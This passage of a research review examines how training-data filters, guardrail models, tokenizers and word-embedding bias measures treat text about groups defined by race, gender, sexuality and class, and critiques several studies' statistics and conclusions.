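Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, recreated C4 without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6%. They labeled dialects with the tweet-trained classifier that Deas and colleagues later used, and found that the list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The later counts by Deas and colleagues imply a similar loss of 37% for African American Language.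 The classifier is often wrong, so some of the removed documents it labeled African American English were probably lists of rap titles.

The blocklist is only a small part of why African American Language is scarce in C4. Without the blocklist, 0.11% of documents would have been in African American Language instead of 0.07%.

Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 patterns of identity terms and measured how strongly each was associated with removal, using pointwise mutual information:

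PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

The value is 0 if documents with the term are removed at the average rate, and positive if they are removed more often. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest values. "Heterosexual" was among them, so the list seems to have removed pages that discuss sexuality in general as well as those about gay people. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage. Most of the sample was text the list was meant to exclude, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people. Both kinds of removal lower the count of "gay" in C4.

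### Filters after C4

Developers have since added classifiers that score the quality of each page. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) names Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models whose developers used such filters. Developers often train these classifiers on another language model's ratings of how educational pages are. FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passes a filter of this kind, has a share of African American Language about 30 times lower than FineWeb's.

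Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters on web text from RedPajama-v2, and 13 of them gave higher scores to White Mainstream English than to African American Language. They chose texts that the dialect classifier had given a probability of at least 0.8. But in C4, annotators had found African American Language in fewer than a third of such texts, so some filters may have been rejecting lists of performers' names, which most developers would want removed. In a second test, on texts from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversation higher than lyrics and tweets. Transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

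Toxicity filters can also wrongly flag a group's own vocabulary as abuse. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, includes "cunty", a compliment derived from an insult. The classifier that filtered Dolma flagged 7.81% of the collection's harmless examples as toxic, and a version of the hate-speech model HateBERT flagged 31.16%. A filter that makes these errors removes conversations among queer people while keeping news reports about them.

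### A 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In June 2026, researchers audited seven systems using sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people of a particular gender or regional origin. Four of the systems were filters for training text: the Shutterstock list, which is the word list behind C4's blocklist; Hatebase, a list of hate-speech terms; the Dolma toxicity classifier; and HateBERT. The other three were guardrails, models that check users' prompts and a chatbot's answers. Guardrails don't change the corpus, but the researchers wanted to know whether groups that lose text before training also lose it afterwards.

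| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma classifier (filter) | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Hatebase (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
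| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The auditors conclude that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups. Their figures for transgender people support this for the three guardrails and the Shutterstock list. But Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

The auditors calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Among those sentences, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the ones about transgender people. This rate doesn't show what share of all text about transgender people the list would remove.

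Restricting the set in this way can create a difference between groups or hide one. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the Shutterstock list flags 200 sentences about each. Other filters flag a different 200 sentences about the first group but only 50 about the second. The list's rate is 200 / 400, or 50%, for the first group and 200 / 250, or 80%, for the second, even though it flagged the same number of sentences about each group and fewer sentences about the second group were flagged overall. If every filter instead flagged twice as many sentences about the second group as about the first, both rates would be 50%. The guardrail rates are also hard to interpret, because the flagged sentences about transgender people may include more pornography than those about cisgender people.

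For men, the four filters' rates add up to 76.9%, so at least 23% of the sentences triggered none of the filters. Those sentences must have entered the set in some other way, perhaps because the auditors selected them with different thresholds.

### How much text the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, provide the missing base rates. They used the same August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot but started from all the text in their samples that mentioned people they could identify in Wikidata, a public database. They also report results for combinations of gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

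| | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mentions per sample | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| Removed by Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Removed by Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Removed by Wikipedia-based quality filter | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Removed by OpenWebText-based quality filter | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

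The Shutterstock list removed 2% to 4% of mentions, far less than the 47% to 77% in the later audit. It affected Western women most, while Hatebase affected post-colonial women most, so comparing groups by gender or origin alone would not show which group loses the most text. The words that most often triggered the Shutterstock list were sexual. In sentences flagged by the word lists and toxicity classifiers, the most common occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common occupations in the unfiltered text.

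These removals barely change the gender balance of the corpus. Women receive 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list. The OpenWebText-based quality filter raises women's share to 24.7%, because it removes more text about men. These figures cover only people famous enough to be in Wikidata, and the filters may affect text about ordinary people differently.

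Outsiders can rarely repeat such a test on the text used to train a commercial model. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now tend to describe their filters in general terms and keep the scripts private.

### What people would have kept

For the 2026 audit, two annotators also read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged, many because they contained practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine warts.

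Both annotators were interns on the project, and the auditors present their judgements as a first pass. Two people are enough to show that filters discard much text that some readers would keep, but the 88.5% figure could easily change with other annotators. Some of their decisions are hard to reconcile. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities and 22 for keeping because the text made sex workers visible, but both sets include advertisements for sexual services. They also judged single sentences, whereas C4's blocklist discards a whole document for one word.

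### Regions with too few sentences

To find out whose text disappears, the auditors sorted mentions of origin into 17 world regions. They excluded seven regions from the main analysis because each had fewer than 50 sentences. None of the ten remaining regions is in Africa or South America, so the audit has no main result for either continent.

Since the set consists mainly of sentences the filters flagged, a region can fall below 50 either because the corpus seldom mentions it or because the filters seldom flag the sentences that do. A table of all mentions before filtering would show which explanation is right.

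The results for groups just above the threshold are also uncertain. The published percentages for genderfluid and gender-nonconforming people are all multiples of 1/55, so that group probably had 55 sentences, and one sentence changes its rate by almost two percentage points. The result for Central America may have a different problem. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of those sentences, a rate so high that many may come from one kind of page, such as pornography.

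The audit reports gender and region separately. Combining them would have left more groups with fewer than 50 sentences. Eastern Europe appears to have had 63, so if half were about women, Eastern European women would have been excluded too. Stranisci and Hardmeier avoided this by using only two broad categories of origin. This kept over 5,000 mentions in their smallest group but put Nigerian and African American women in the same group.

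## Names as a substitute for identity terms

A first name can signal race and gender together. An American reader will probably take someone called Lakisha to be a Black woman, even if the text never mentions her race. This is useful because English has few single words for people who belong to two groups at once, and a search for "Black" and "woman" also finds passages about women in black dresses. Names also help identify members of groups whose identity writers usually leave unstated. For example, a journalist who would never write "a white man" may well write "Brad".

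In *Unequal Representations*, Lepori (2020) made early use of names to represent combined groups. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, has one entry per word and so none for "Black woman". Lepori instead used names common among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Black women's names had weaker links to words for women than white women's names did, and weaker links to "Black", "Africa" and a list of countries than Black men's names did. This fits Crenshaw's point that people often take "women" to mean white women. But in BERT, a more complex model, Black women's names had weaker links to words for women than Black men's names did. Because the names failed this basic check, Lepori used phrases such as "Black woman" for BERT.

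### Assigning names to groups

Researchers usually take the link between names and groups from official records. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) uses the voter files of six Southern US states, where people state their race when they register. For each of about 136,000 first names, it gives the share of voters with that name who are white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or other.

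Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, used these shares to sort names into groups. They kept a name if at least 90% of the voters who had it belonged to one racial group, assigned it the majority gender in Social Security records, and selected 40 names for each combination of race and gender. Too few names qualified for Hispanic men, Asian men and Asian women, so they added some from a smaller list and lowered the threshold to 80% for Asian names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reused the 320 names to test how models screen job applicants. It treats the labels as what a name signals about race and gender, not as facts about anyone who has it.

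A strict cut-off produces clear groups but loses people whose names are shared across groups. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) compiled the smaller list from mortgage applications and checked it on 20,000 other applicants. Most white applicants had names with a white share above 85%. Most Black applicants had names with a Black share below 20%, so a search for distinctively Black names would miss them. A count by name can therefore make Black women seem much rarer than white women in a corpus that mentions both equally often.

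The label also depends on who is in the records. Suppose a name is five times as common among Black people as among everyone else. In the Southern voter files, which are 21.8% Black, about 58% of the people with that name would be Black. In the mortgage data, which are 4.2% Black, the figure would be about 18%. A researcher with a 50% cut-off would therefore label the name Black using the voter files but not using the mortgage data.

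Some groups have no distinctive names. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) found no first name in the voter data whose bearers were mostly American Indian or Alaska Native. They also note that disability and sexual orientation are hard to infer from names, so names are little use for finding mentions of older gay men.

The gender people associate with a name can differ between countries and change over time. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, point out that Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Many Chinese names lose their gender cues when written in the Latin alphabet. Names also suggest social class, region and when a family immigrated, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) acknowledges about its own test of résumé screening.

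The resulting errors affect some groups far more than others. Gautam and colleagues cite a test that compared software's guesses of race from names with the self-reported identities of nearly 20,000 social science authors. The software misclassified Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African authors 55–75% of the time, but white, Chinese, and Korean authors less than 10% of the time. Gautam and colleagues conclude that nobody should take name-based results seriously without self-reported data to check them against. They are right about claims about people, but the objection is weaker when a researcher claims only to have counted names associated with a group.

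### Which names have their own token

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) make a claim of this narrower kind in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, which examines how language models split names before processing them.

A tokenizer is a program that divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In one common method, byte-pair encoding, developers build the vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Frequent names therefore tend to become single tokens, while rare names are split into several. For example, "Emily" may be one token while "Emilee" is split into "Emi" and "lee". In Wikipedia and a large collection of books, An and Rudinger found that single-token names were more frequent on average than names split into several tokens.

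A tokenizer's vocabulary is a rough record of which names were common in the text used to build it, and outsiders can often inspect it even if the training corpus is secret. The record is rough because developers may build the tokenizer from a different sample of text than the training corpus, and because a name either has a token or does not.

Nayeem and Rafiei collected 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's voter file of June 2022, and ran them through 12 tokenizers. Some tokenizers split names identically, which left eight distinct patterns. Only 23,095 names, or fewer than 5%, were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. To compare groups, they used 7,469 names that each belonged to at least 100 people, of whom at least 70% were one race and at least 70% were one gender.

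| Group associated with the name | Names | Single token in at least one tokenizer | Single token in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
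| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

Names associated with Black women come last in both columns. The 1.4% in the last column represents 12 names, compared with more than 200 for white men.

Counting by race or gender alone would hide much of this range. The share with a token in at least one tokenizer is 17.6% for all Black names and 25.7% for all women's names, both well above the 12.1% for Black women's names. However, the figure for Black women is no lower than the separate race and gender gaps would predict. The odds of having a token (the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one) are about 5.5 times as high for white men's names as for Black men's. If the same ratio held among women, about 9% of Black women's names would have a token, slightly less than the actual share.

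Some groups' names are longer or less common, which explains part of the gap. After adjusting for length and for the number of people with each name, Nayeem and Rafiei found that Black names still had 0.42 times the odds of white names, and Hispanic names 0.47 times. Asian and Pacific Islander names had 1.55 times the odds of white names, and men's names had 3.36 times the odds of women's. The adjustment doesn't account for how often a name appears in text. We would expect the remaining gaps if the training text mentioned white men more often than their share of the population would suggest. Nayeem and Rafiei had no counts from the training text, so they could not test this.

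The table's percentages are shares of names, not of people. A Black woman called Michelle may well have a single-token name, but the sample leaves out names that people of several races share. Nayeem and Rafiei also accepted a name if any of eight versions of it was a single token, including lower-case versions, so "Mark" and "Grace" could qualify because "mark" and "grace" are ordinary words. The last column is probably too low for every group, because a name had to pass in all 12 tokenizers and the test probably failed on DeepSeek's. For names in their usual form, capitalized and preceded by a space, the published counts range from 5,051 to 14,528 in the other 11 tokenizers but are zero for DeepSeek's, which is implausible for a tokenizer that handles English.

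### Whether a single token matters

Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether models respond differently to single-token names. They made 200 pairs, each with one single-token name and one name of two or three tokens. Both names in a pair came from the same race and gender group and were similar in length and in how many people had them. They gave three small models, from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families, the same description of an applicant or patient with one name or the other, and had each model supply one adjective to complete a sentence about how the person seemed.

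The researchers scored each name by the adjectives the model considered likely:

score = Σ (probability of adjective × weight of adjective)

For a fellowship application, "excellent" has a weight of 5, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For a patient, words such as "worried" have positive weights, so a high score means greater concern. The researchers calculated the score at a middle layer of the model and at the output, where the model predicts the next word. The table gives the average score of single-token names minus the average score of names split into several tokens, for the half of the pairs that the researchers had not used to set up the test.

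| Task | Gap at a middle layer | Gap at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship (promise) | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring (competence) | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Clinical assessment (concern) | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending (trustworthiness) | 0.051 | 0.081 |

At the middle layer, single-token names scored higher than multi-token names on all four tasks and in all eight race and gender groups. Most of the effect came from Qwen, where the fellowship gap was 0.366, compared with 0.026 in Llama and 0.001 in Ministral. At the output, the gaps for hiring and clinical assessment reversed, and the fellowship gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The study gives good evidence that some models process single-token and multi-token names differently, but not that people with single-token names get better treatment.

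The middle-layer gap was largest for Black names on every task. In the fellowship test, it was 0.179 for Black names and 0.111 for white names. Each racial group had only 25 test pairs (12 or 13 per gender), so the margins of error overlap widely.

The design also cannot separate the effect of tokenization from that of rarity in the training text, because the researchers matched names by how many people had them rather than how often they appear in that text. An and Rudinger had earlier shown that tokenization is not the whole explanation. They put 686 names into everyday situations and recorded which wrong answers misled a version of BERT. Even among single-token names, the pattern of mistakes perfectly separated Black women's names from white women's.

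In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models to fill a blank with one of two names and collected 300,000 answers. The models chose popular names more often, and popularity had a larger effect than race. Anyone who uses names to test a model for racial bias may therefore also be measuring how common the names are.

### Name frequency and a measure of bias

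Frequency can also distort measurements of a corpus. The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, is a popular way to measure whether a corpus portrays one group more favourably than another. For each pleasant or unpleasant word w, it compares two average similarities in a word embedding trained on the corpus:

s(w) = average similarity of w to white names − average similarity of w to Black names

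The basic score is the sum of s(w) over the pleasant words minus the sum over the unpleasant ones. A positive score suggests anti-Black bias.

Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, calculated this score for 214 American metropolitan areas from 1.12 billion tweets. They compared it with five other measures of racial attitudes or segregation in the same places. In the table, 0 means no relationship, and in the first row 1 or −1 would mean a perfect one.

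| Controlling for | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Income, education, population and region | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

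Three of the relationships in the first two rows are the opposite of what was expected, even though all of them are statistically significant, which would normally suggest that the score measures something real. For example, areas with more racial resentment scored lower for anti-Black bias in their tweets. Once van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones, none of the five relationships was significant.

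Black names score higher for negative association in places where few Black people live, and a proposed explanation is word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and word embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Rare names therefore end up closer to negative words whatever people write about them, and Black names are rare in tweets from these places.

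The evidence is strongest for implicit bias, where the figure falls from 0.23 to 0.06. For segregation, the figure is −0.12 under all three sets of controls, so name frequency explains no more of that relationship than the other controls do. Still, a score that mostly reflects how rare the names are is a poor measure of portrayal. Lepori's comparison of Black and white women's names in GloVe may have a similar problem, because it did not control for frequency.

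One group's names can occur much more often than another's. *Argument from Old Man's View* (Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, 2020) applied the WEAT to three collections of online debates. In one version of the test, the European-American names occurred on average 54.8 times as often as the African-American ones. This ratio doesn't show how much more often the debates mentioned white people, since most Black Americans do not have a distinctively Black name, but the scores do depend on very little text about one of the groups. In the smallest collection, African-American names shared a sentence with one of the test's pleasant or unpleasant words only 19 times, compared with 1,958 times for European-American names. In posts by women on the site debate.org, 41 of the African-American names never appeared.

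These collections scored −0.06, 0.29 and 0.41 on a standardised version of the measure, far below the 1.44 for an embedding trained on Common Crawl. If rarity always pushed names towards negative words, they should have shown strong anti-Black bias. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth used a different embedding method from van Loon and colleagues, which may explain the discrepancy, or the African-American names may have been too rare for the scores to be meaningful.

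Famous people can also distort the results. The list of women's names included "Sarah", which on debate.org often appeared beside "Palin", the surname of the 2008 Republican vice-presidential candidate, so words such as "president" and "conservative" ranked high among words near women's names. The fewer times a group's names appear in a corpus, the more easily one well-known person can skew how the group seems to be portrayed.

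## Stereotypes of combined groups in web text

A first name can suggest that someone is a Black woman, but it seldom shows whether a person is poor, disabled or gay. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, 2024) presents Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction (FISE), a method that needs neither names nor phrases such as "poor woman". It uses separate word lists for groups such as men, women and rich people to estimate which traits and occupations a corpus associates with each combination of groups.

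### Placing a word on two scales

FISE uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two words measures how closely their vectors align in direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. Static embeddings such as GloVe have one vector per word, so they have none for the two-word phrase "Black woman".

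Charlesworth and colleagues get around this by measuring each axis separately. A word's position on a scale running between groups A and B is:

position = average similarity to the words for A − average similarity to the words for B

Each group has a list of 12 words. The list for rich people, for example, includes "wealthy" and "affluent". Each word is assigned to one of four quadrants based on its calculated position on two scales.

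Suppose a corpus contains an invented trait word, "morvish", and each group's list has only two words:

| Group | Similarity to first word | Similarity to second word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Women | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| White | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Black | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

On the gender scale, "morvish" scores 0.31 − 0.27 = 0.04, on the men's side. On the race scale, it scores 0.22 − 0.25 = −0.03, on the Black side. FISE therefore assigns the word to Black men. The calculation does not test whether any passage calls a Black man morvish, and it would produce an answer even if the corpus mentioned no Black men.

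The main results come from GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl. Charlesworth and colleagues repeated the trait analysis with two sets of static embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and also with BERT, which represents a word differently depending on the sentence around it.

### A test on real occupations

Charlesworth and colleagues first tried FISE on 143 occupations and compared the results with US labour statistics for 2022. They classed an occupation as male if men held more than half the jobs, and as white if the white share of workers exceeded the Black share by more than 50 percentage points. An occupation whose workers were 65% white and 20% Black would therefore count as Black.

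| Group | Share of occupations, labour statistics | Share of occupations, FISE |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 48% | 59% |
| White women | 37% | 20% |
| Black men | 10% | 12% |
| Black women | 5% | 9% |

They report that the two sets of shares do not differ significantly (p = 0.06). But their published statistic matches a test on 100 occupations. With 143 occupations, the same percentages give a p-value of about 0.01, which is significant. The largest gap is for white women, who get 20% of occupations instead of 37%.

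A harder test is whether FISE puts each occupation in the right quadrant. It was right for 57% of occupations by gender and race, 47% by gender and class, and 51% by race and class. Random assignment using the published shares would be right about 37%, 27% and 37% of the time, so FISE beats chance, though not by enough to trust it on a single word. By race and class, labelling every occupation "white and rich" would be right 53% of the time, slightly more often than FISE. Charlesworth and colleagues describe FISE's rates as no better than chance, but their statistics imply that they set chance at 50%, which is too high for four quadrants.

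Many of the errors involved occupations near a dividing line. For example, FISE assigned judges and accountants to white men, although women hold slightly more than half of those jobs. FISE was right about 70% of the time for occupations with a clear majority on each axis. The published statistics imply that this result is based on only 27 to 42 occupations per comparison.

### How many traits each group gets

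The results for traits can't be checked in the same way, because no official statistics record which groups are honest or greedy. Charlesworth and colleagues used the 50 adjectives that people rated most positive and the 50 they rated most negative on a longer list. The table shows the share of these adjectives assigned to each combination of race and gender. The BERT column gives the range across three ways of extracting the numbers.

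| Group | GloVe, Common Crawl | GloVe, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 46% | 40% | 26–35% |
| White women | 30% | 21% | 24% | 45–61% |
| Black men | 6% | 10% | 15% | 2–9% |
| Black women | 5% | 23% | 21% | 6–19% |

White men have the largest share in all three static embeddings, which supports Charlesworth and colleagues' conclusion that powerful groups dominate English. The evidence for their conclusion that Black women are close to invisible is much weaker, because Black women's share is over four times as high in the Wikipedia embeddings as in Common Crawl, and in one of them it exceeds white women's.

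White women rank first in BERT. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that static embeddings reflect the default group, while BERT picks out unexpected combinations, such as women who also belong to a powerful group. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it.

### Trait frequency and mention frequency

The paper calls these shares "frequencies", but they measure how many adjectives are associated with each group, not how often the group is mentioned. The 59% for white men means that 59 of the 100 adjectives fell in their quadrant. Each adjective counts once, however often it occurs in the corpus. Black women could be mentioned ten times as often as white men and still have only five of the adjectives associated with them.

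Publicity for the study confused the two. The summary of *The Stereotypes Lurking in Our Language* (2024), an article in Kellogg Insight, which Charlesworth's business school publishes, states that rich and white people dominate in "how frequently they are discussed", but FISE did not count mentions of any group. Northwestern University's press release, *Kellogg study suggests that some intersectional groups are more represented than others*, refers to 59% of traits "in the English language", although the researchers had selected the 100 adjectives for being strongly positive or negative.

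Trait shares also don't show how much closer an adjective is to one group than to another. If "honest" had an average similarity of 0.300 to the white words and 0.299 to the Black words, it would count entirely towards white people. Fifty adjectives with gaps that small would produce the same shares as fifty that writers hardly ever used for Black people.

### Moving the midpoint

Five adjectives are too few to show whether the traits associated with Black women are mostly positive. Charlesworth and colleagues therefore standardised the scores before comparing positivity, which spread the adjectives more evenly across the quadrants. The published percentages imply these numbers for GloVe and Common Crawl:

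| Group | Adjectives before standardising | Adjectives after | Positive adjectives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59 | 32 | 18 (56%) |
| White women | 30 | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| Black men | 6 | 23 | 10 (43%) |
| Black women | 5 | 27 | 13 (48%) |

Black women move from last place to second, although the text has not changed. The contrast between 59% and 5% therefore depends on treating equal similarity to the two race lists as neutral. That would be reasonable if the lists differed only in race, but the white list also includes nationality words such as "American", on the grounds that people tend to picture Americans as white. An adjective common in writing about the United States could score as more similar to the white list for that reason alone.

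Since half the adjectives are positive, a group with no slant should score about 50%. All four combinations of race and gender are fairly close to that. Kellogg Insight overstates these small differences when it reports that traits associated with white men and women are largely positive and those associated with Black men and women tend to be negative.

Class makes a much bigger difference. Of the adjectives assigned to rich white people, 78% were positive, compared with 69% for rich Black people, 26% for poor white people and 21% (5 of 24) for poor Black people. Rich groups also got more adjectives that suggest warmth and competence. Charlesworth and colleagues note that surveys often find rich people seen as competent but cold, and suggest that indirect measures are more likely to show a general halo effect. Ambiguous words may partly explain this gap between rich and poor. "Poor" also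 describes bad service or bad eyesight, and "needy", another word on the list for poor people, is also used to criticize someone's personality.

Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that some group words have several meanings. They argue that the words in a list together indicate the intended group, and they found similar results with lists of 4 and 12 words. This is a good answer to worries about one odd word, but comparing the lists would not reveal a slant that both share.

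In an Italian version of FISE, the results changed with the word lists. In *Detecting Bias and Intersectional Bias in Italian Word Embeddings and Language Models*, Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki (2025) translated the lists and replaced "American" with "Italian". Because many Italian nouns and adjectives have masculine and feminine forms, they averaged the two forms of each occupation and trait. In static embeddings, 75.6% of occupations fell on the Black side, and Black women got more words than any other group, the reverse of the main English result. When Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki replaced the list for Black people with one for Romanians, Italy's largest immigrant group, the results matched the stereotypes they had expected.

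A fault in the translated list is a more likely reason for the Italian results than Italian writers associating most occupations with Black people. "Nero", the Italian for "black", also appears in "lavoro nero", meaning undeclared work, which may have linked the word to occupations.

### Distortion from rare words

The number of mentions can affect FISE's results, even though FISE does not count mentions. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tested a scale with the same formula. They removed or duplicated sentences at random to change how often one group's word occurred, without systematically changing what writers said about the group. The positions of other words shifted, and some moved to the opposite side of the scale. In fastText embeddings, when "he" became rare enough, every word they tested ended up on the female side.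 They found similar distortions on scales from "african" to "european" and from "rich" to "poor".

The distortion in GloVe could also explain another FISE result. After standardising, the adjectives assigned to white men were about five times as common in everyday English as those assigned to Black women. Charlesworth and colleagues take this as a sign that English describes less powerful groups with more unusual words. But Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found that GloVe places common words on the male side and rare ones on the female side even when trained on Wikipedia text with its words randomly shuffled. Shuffled text contains no stereotypes, so the pattern must come from the method. Neither study ran FISE on shuffled text, which would show how much of the result remains when the text has no meaning.

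A related problem is that word vectors in many embeddings point in similar directions, which makes unrelated words look similar. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, corrected for this and repeated ten standard bias tests on seven models. Of the 70 results, 22 gained or lost statistical significance, and most of the apparent racial biases shrank. Only one of GloVe's ten results changed significance, on a test of race where the effect fell from 0.95 to 0.24, while five of BERT's did. Ono and colleagues say research on intersectional stereotypes is among the work that may need rechecking, but stress that their results do not invalidate it.

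### What two scales can miss

Even with perfect word lists and embeddings, FISE assumes that a word's positions on two separate scales show which combined group it belongs to. Crenshaw argued that some discrimination affects Black women specifically as Black women, and stereotypes can work the same way. Suppose writers used an invented word, "morvish", equally often for Black women and white men, but never for Black men or white women. The word would be about as close to "man" as to "woman", and about as close to the white words as to the Black ones, so it would score near zero on both scales and chance would decide its quadrant.

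Charlesworth and colleagues accept that this is a limitation for anyone who thinks an intersection is more than the sum of its parts. They reply that BERT gave broadly similar results when it processed sentences such as "This is a rich Black woman". That is not very reassuring, because the combination of race and gender that came first in BERT was different from the one that came first in the static embeddings.

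The BERT analysis also discards much of the information about combinations. To place "kind" on the class scale, the researchers measured the difference between rich and poor separately for white men, Black men, white women and Black women, then averaged the four. A trait that BERT linked only to rich Black women would show a large difference in one group and small differences in the others, and the average would mostly hide it. Comparing the four differences before averaging would have better tested whether the combination matters.

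Experiments with people suggest that the assumption works better for some traits than for others. In *Intersectional complexity in stereotype content*, Heiserman asked 1,762 people about 360 combinations of gender, sexuality, age, race or ethnicity, and social class. The separate effects of these five axes explained most of the variation in the groups' perceived competence, but only about a third of the variation in their perceived warmth. If written stereotypes follow the same pattern, FISE should be more reliable for words such as "intelligent" than for words such as "friendly".

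An alternative is to give each combination of groups its own vector. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) does this by adding the vectors for a gender word and a race word, or by joining them end to end. Both methods use only the vectors of the separate words, so they contain no more information than FISE about how writers describe Black women in particular. Kocadag and colleagues also note that researchers have not agreed on a measure of intersectional bias in static embeddings.

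## How many mentions of a combined group are enough

A researcher studying how writers describe Black women needs passages about them, which are much rarer than mentions of Black people or of women.

### How cells empty as axes are added

A table that crosses several axes has one cell for each combination of groups, so the number of cells is the product of the number of groups on each axis. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) uses records of 6,889 people from the COMPAS data on American criminal defendants. The records include two sexes, four age bands, four racial groups and seven marital statuses.

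| Axes crossed | Cells | Average people per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 3,445 |
| Sex, age | 8 | 861 |
| Sex, age, race | 32 | 215 |
| Sex, age, race, marital status | 224 | 31 |

Most combined groups are far from the average size. Crossing race with marital status gives only 28 groups, averaging 246 people each, yet the data include just two widowed Hispanic people. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) therefore warns against treating every intersection as a new group and applying methods designed for a single attribute.

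The same multiplication applies to words. If two terms occur independently, the share of documents that contain both is the product of their separate shares. In Llama 2's corpus, "transgender" appears in about 0.25% of documents and "indigenous" in about 0.72%:

0.0025 × 0.0072 = 0.000018, or 18 documents per million

C4 has 365 million documents, according to Nayeem and Rafiei's *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026). If the terms were as common there as in Llama 2's corpus, about 6,500 documents would contain both. A random sample of 100,000 documents would contain about two of these, and roughly one sample in six would contain none. Requiring a third term that appears in 1% of documents would reduce the total for all of C4 to about 65.

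Reading or classifying matches takes much more time and compute than searching for words, so researchers often work with samples. For a combined group, searching the whole corpus and then sampling from the 6,500 matches is much better than sampling the corpus before searching it.

### Same text, different people

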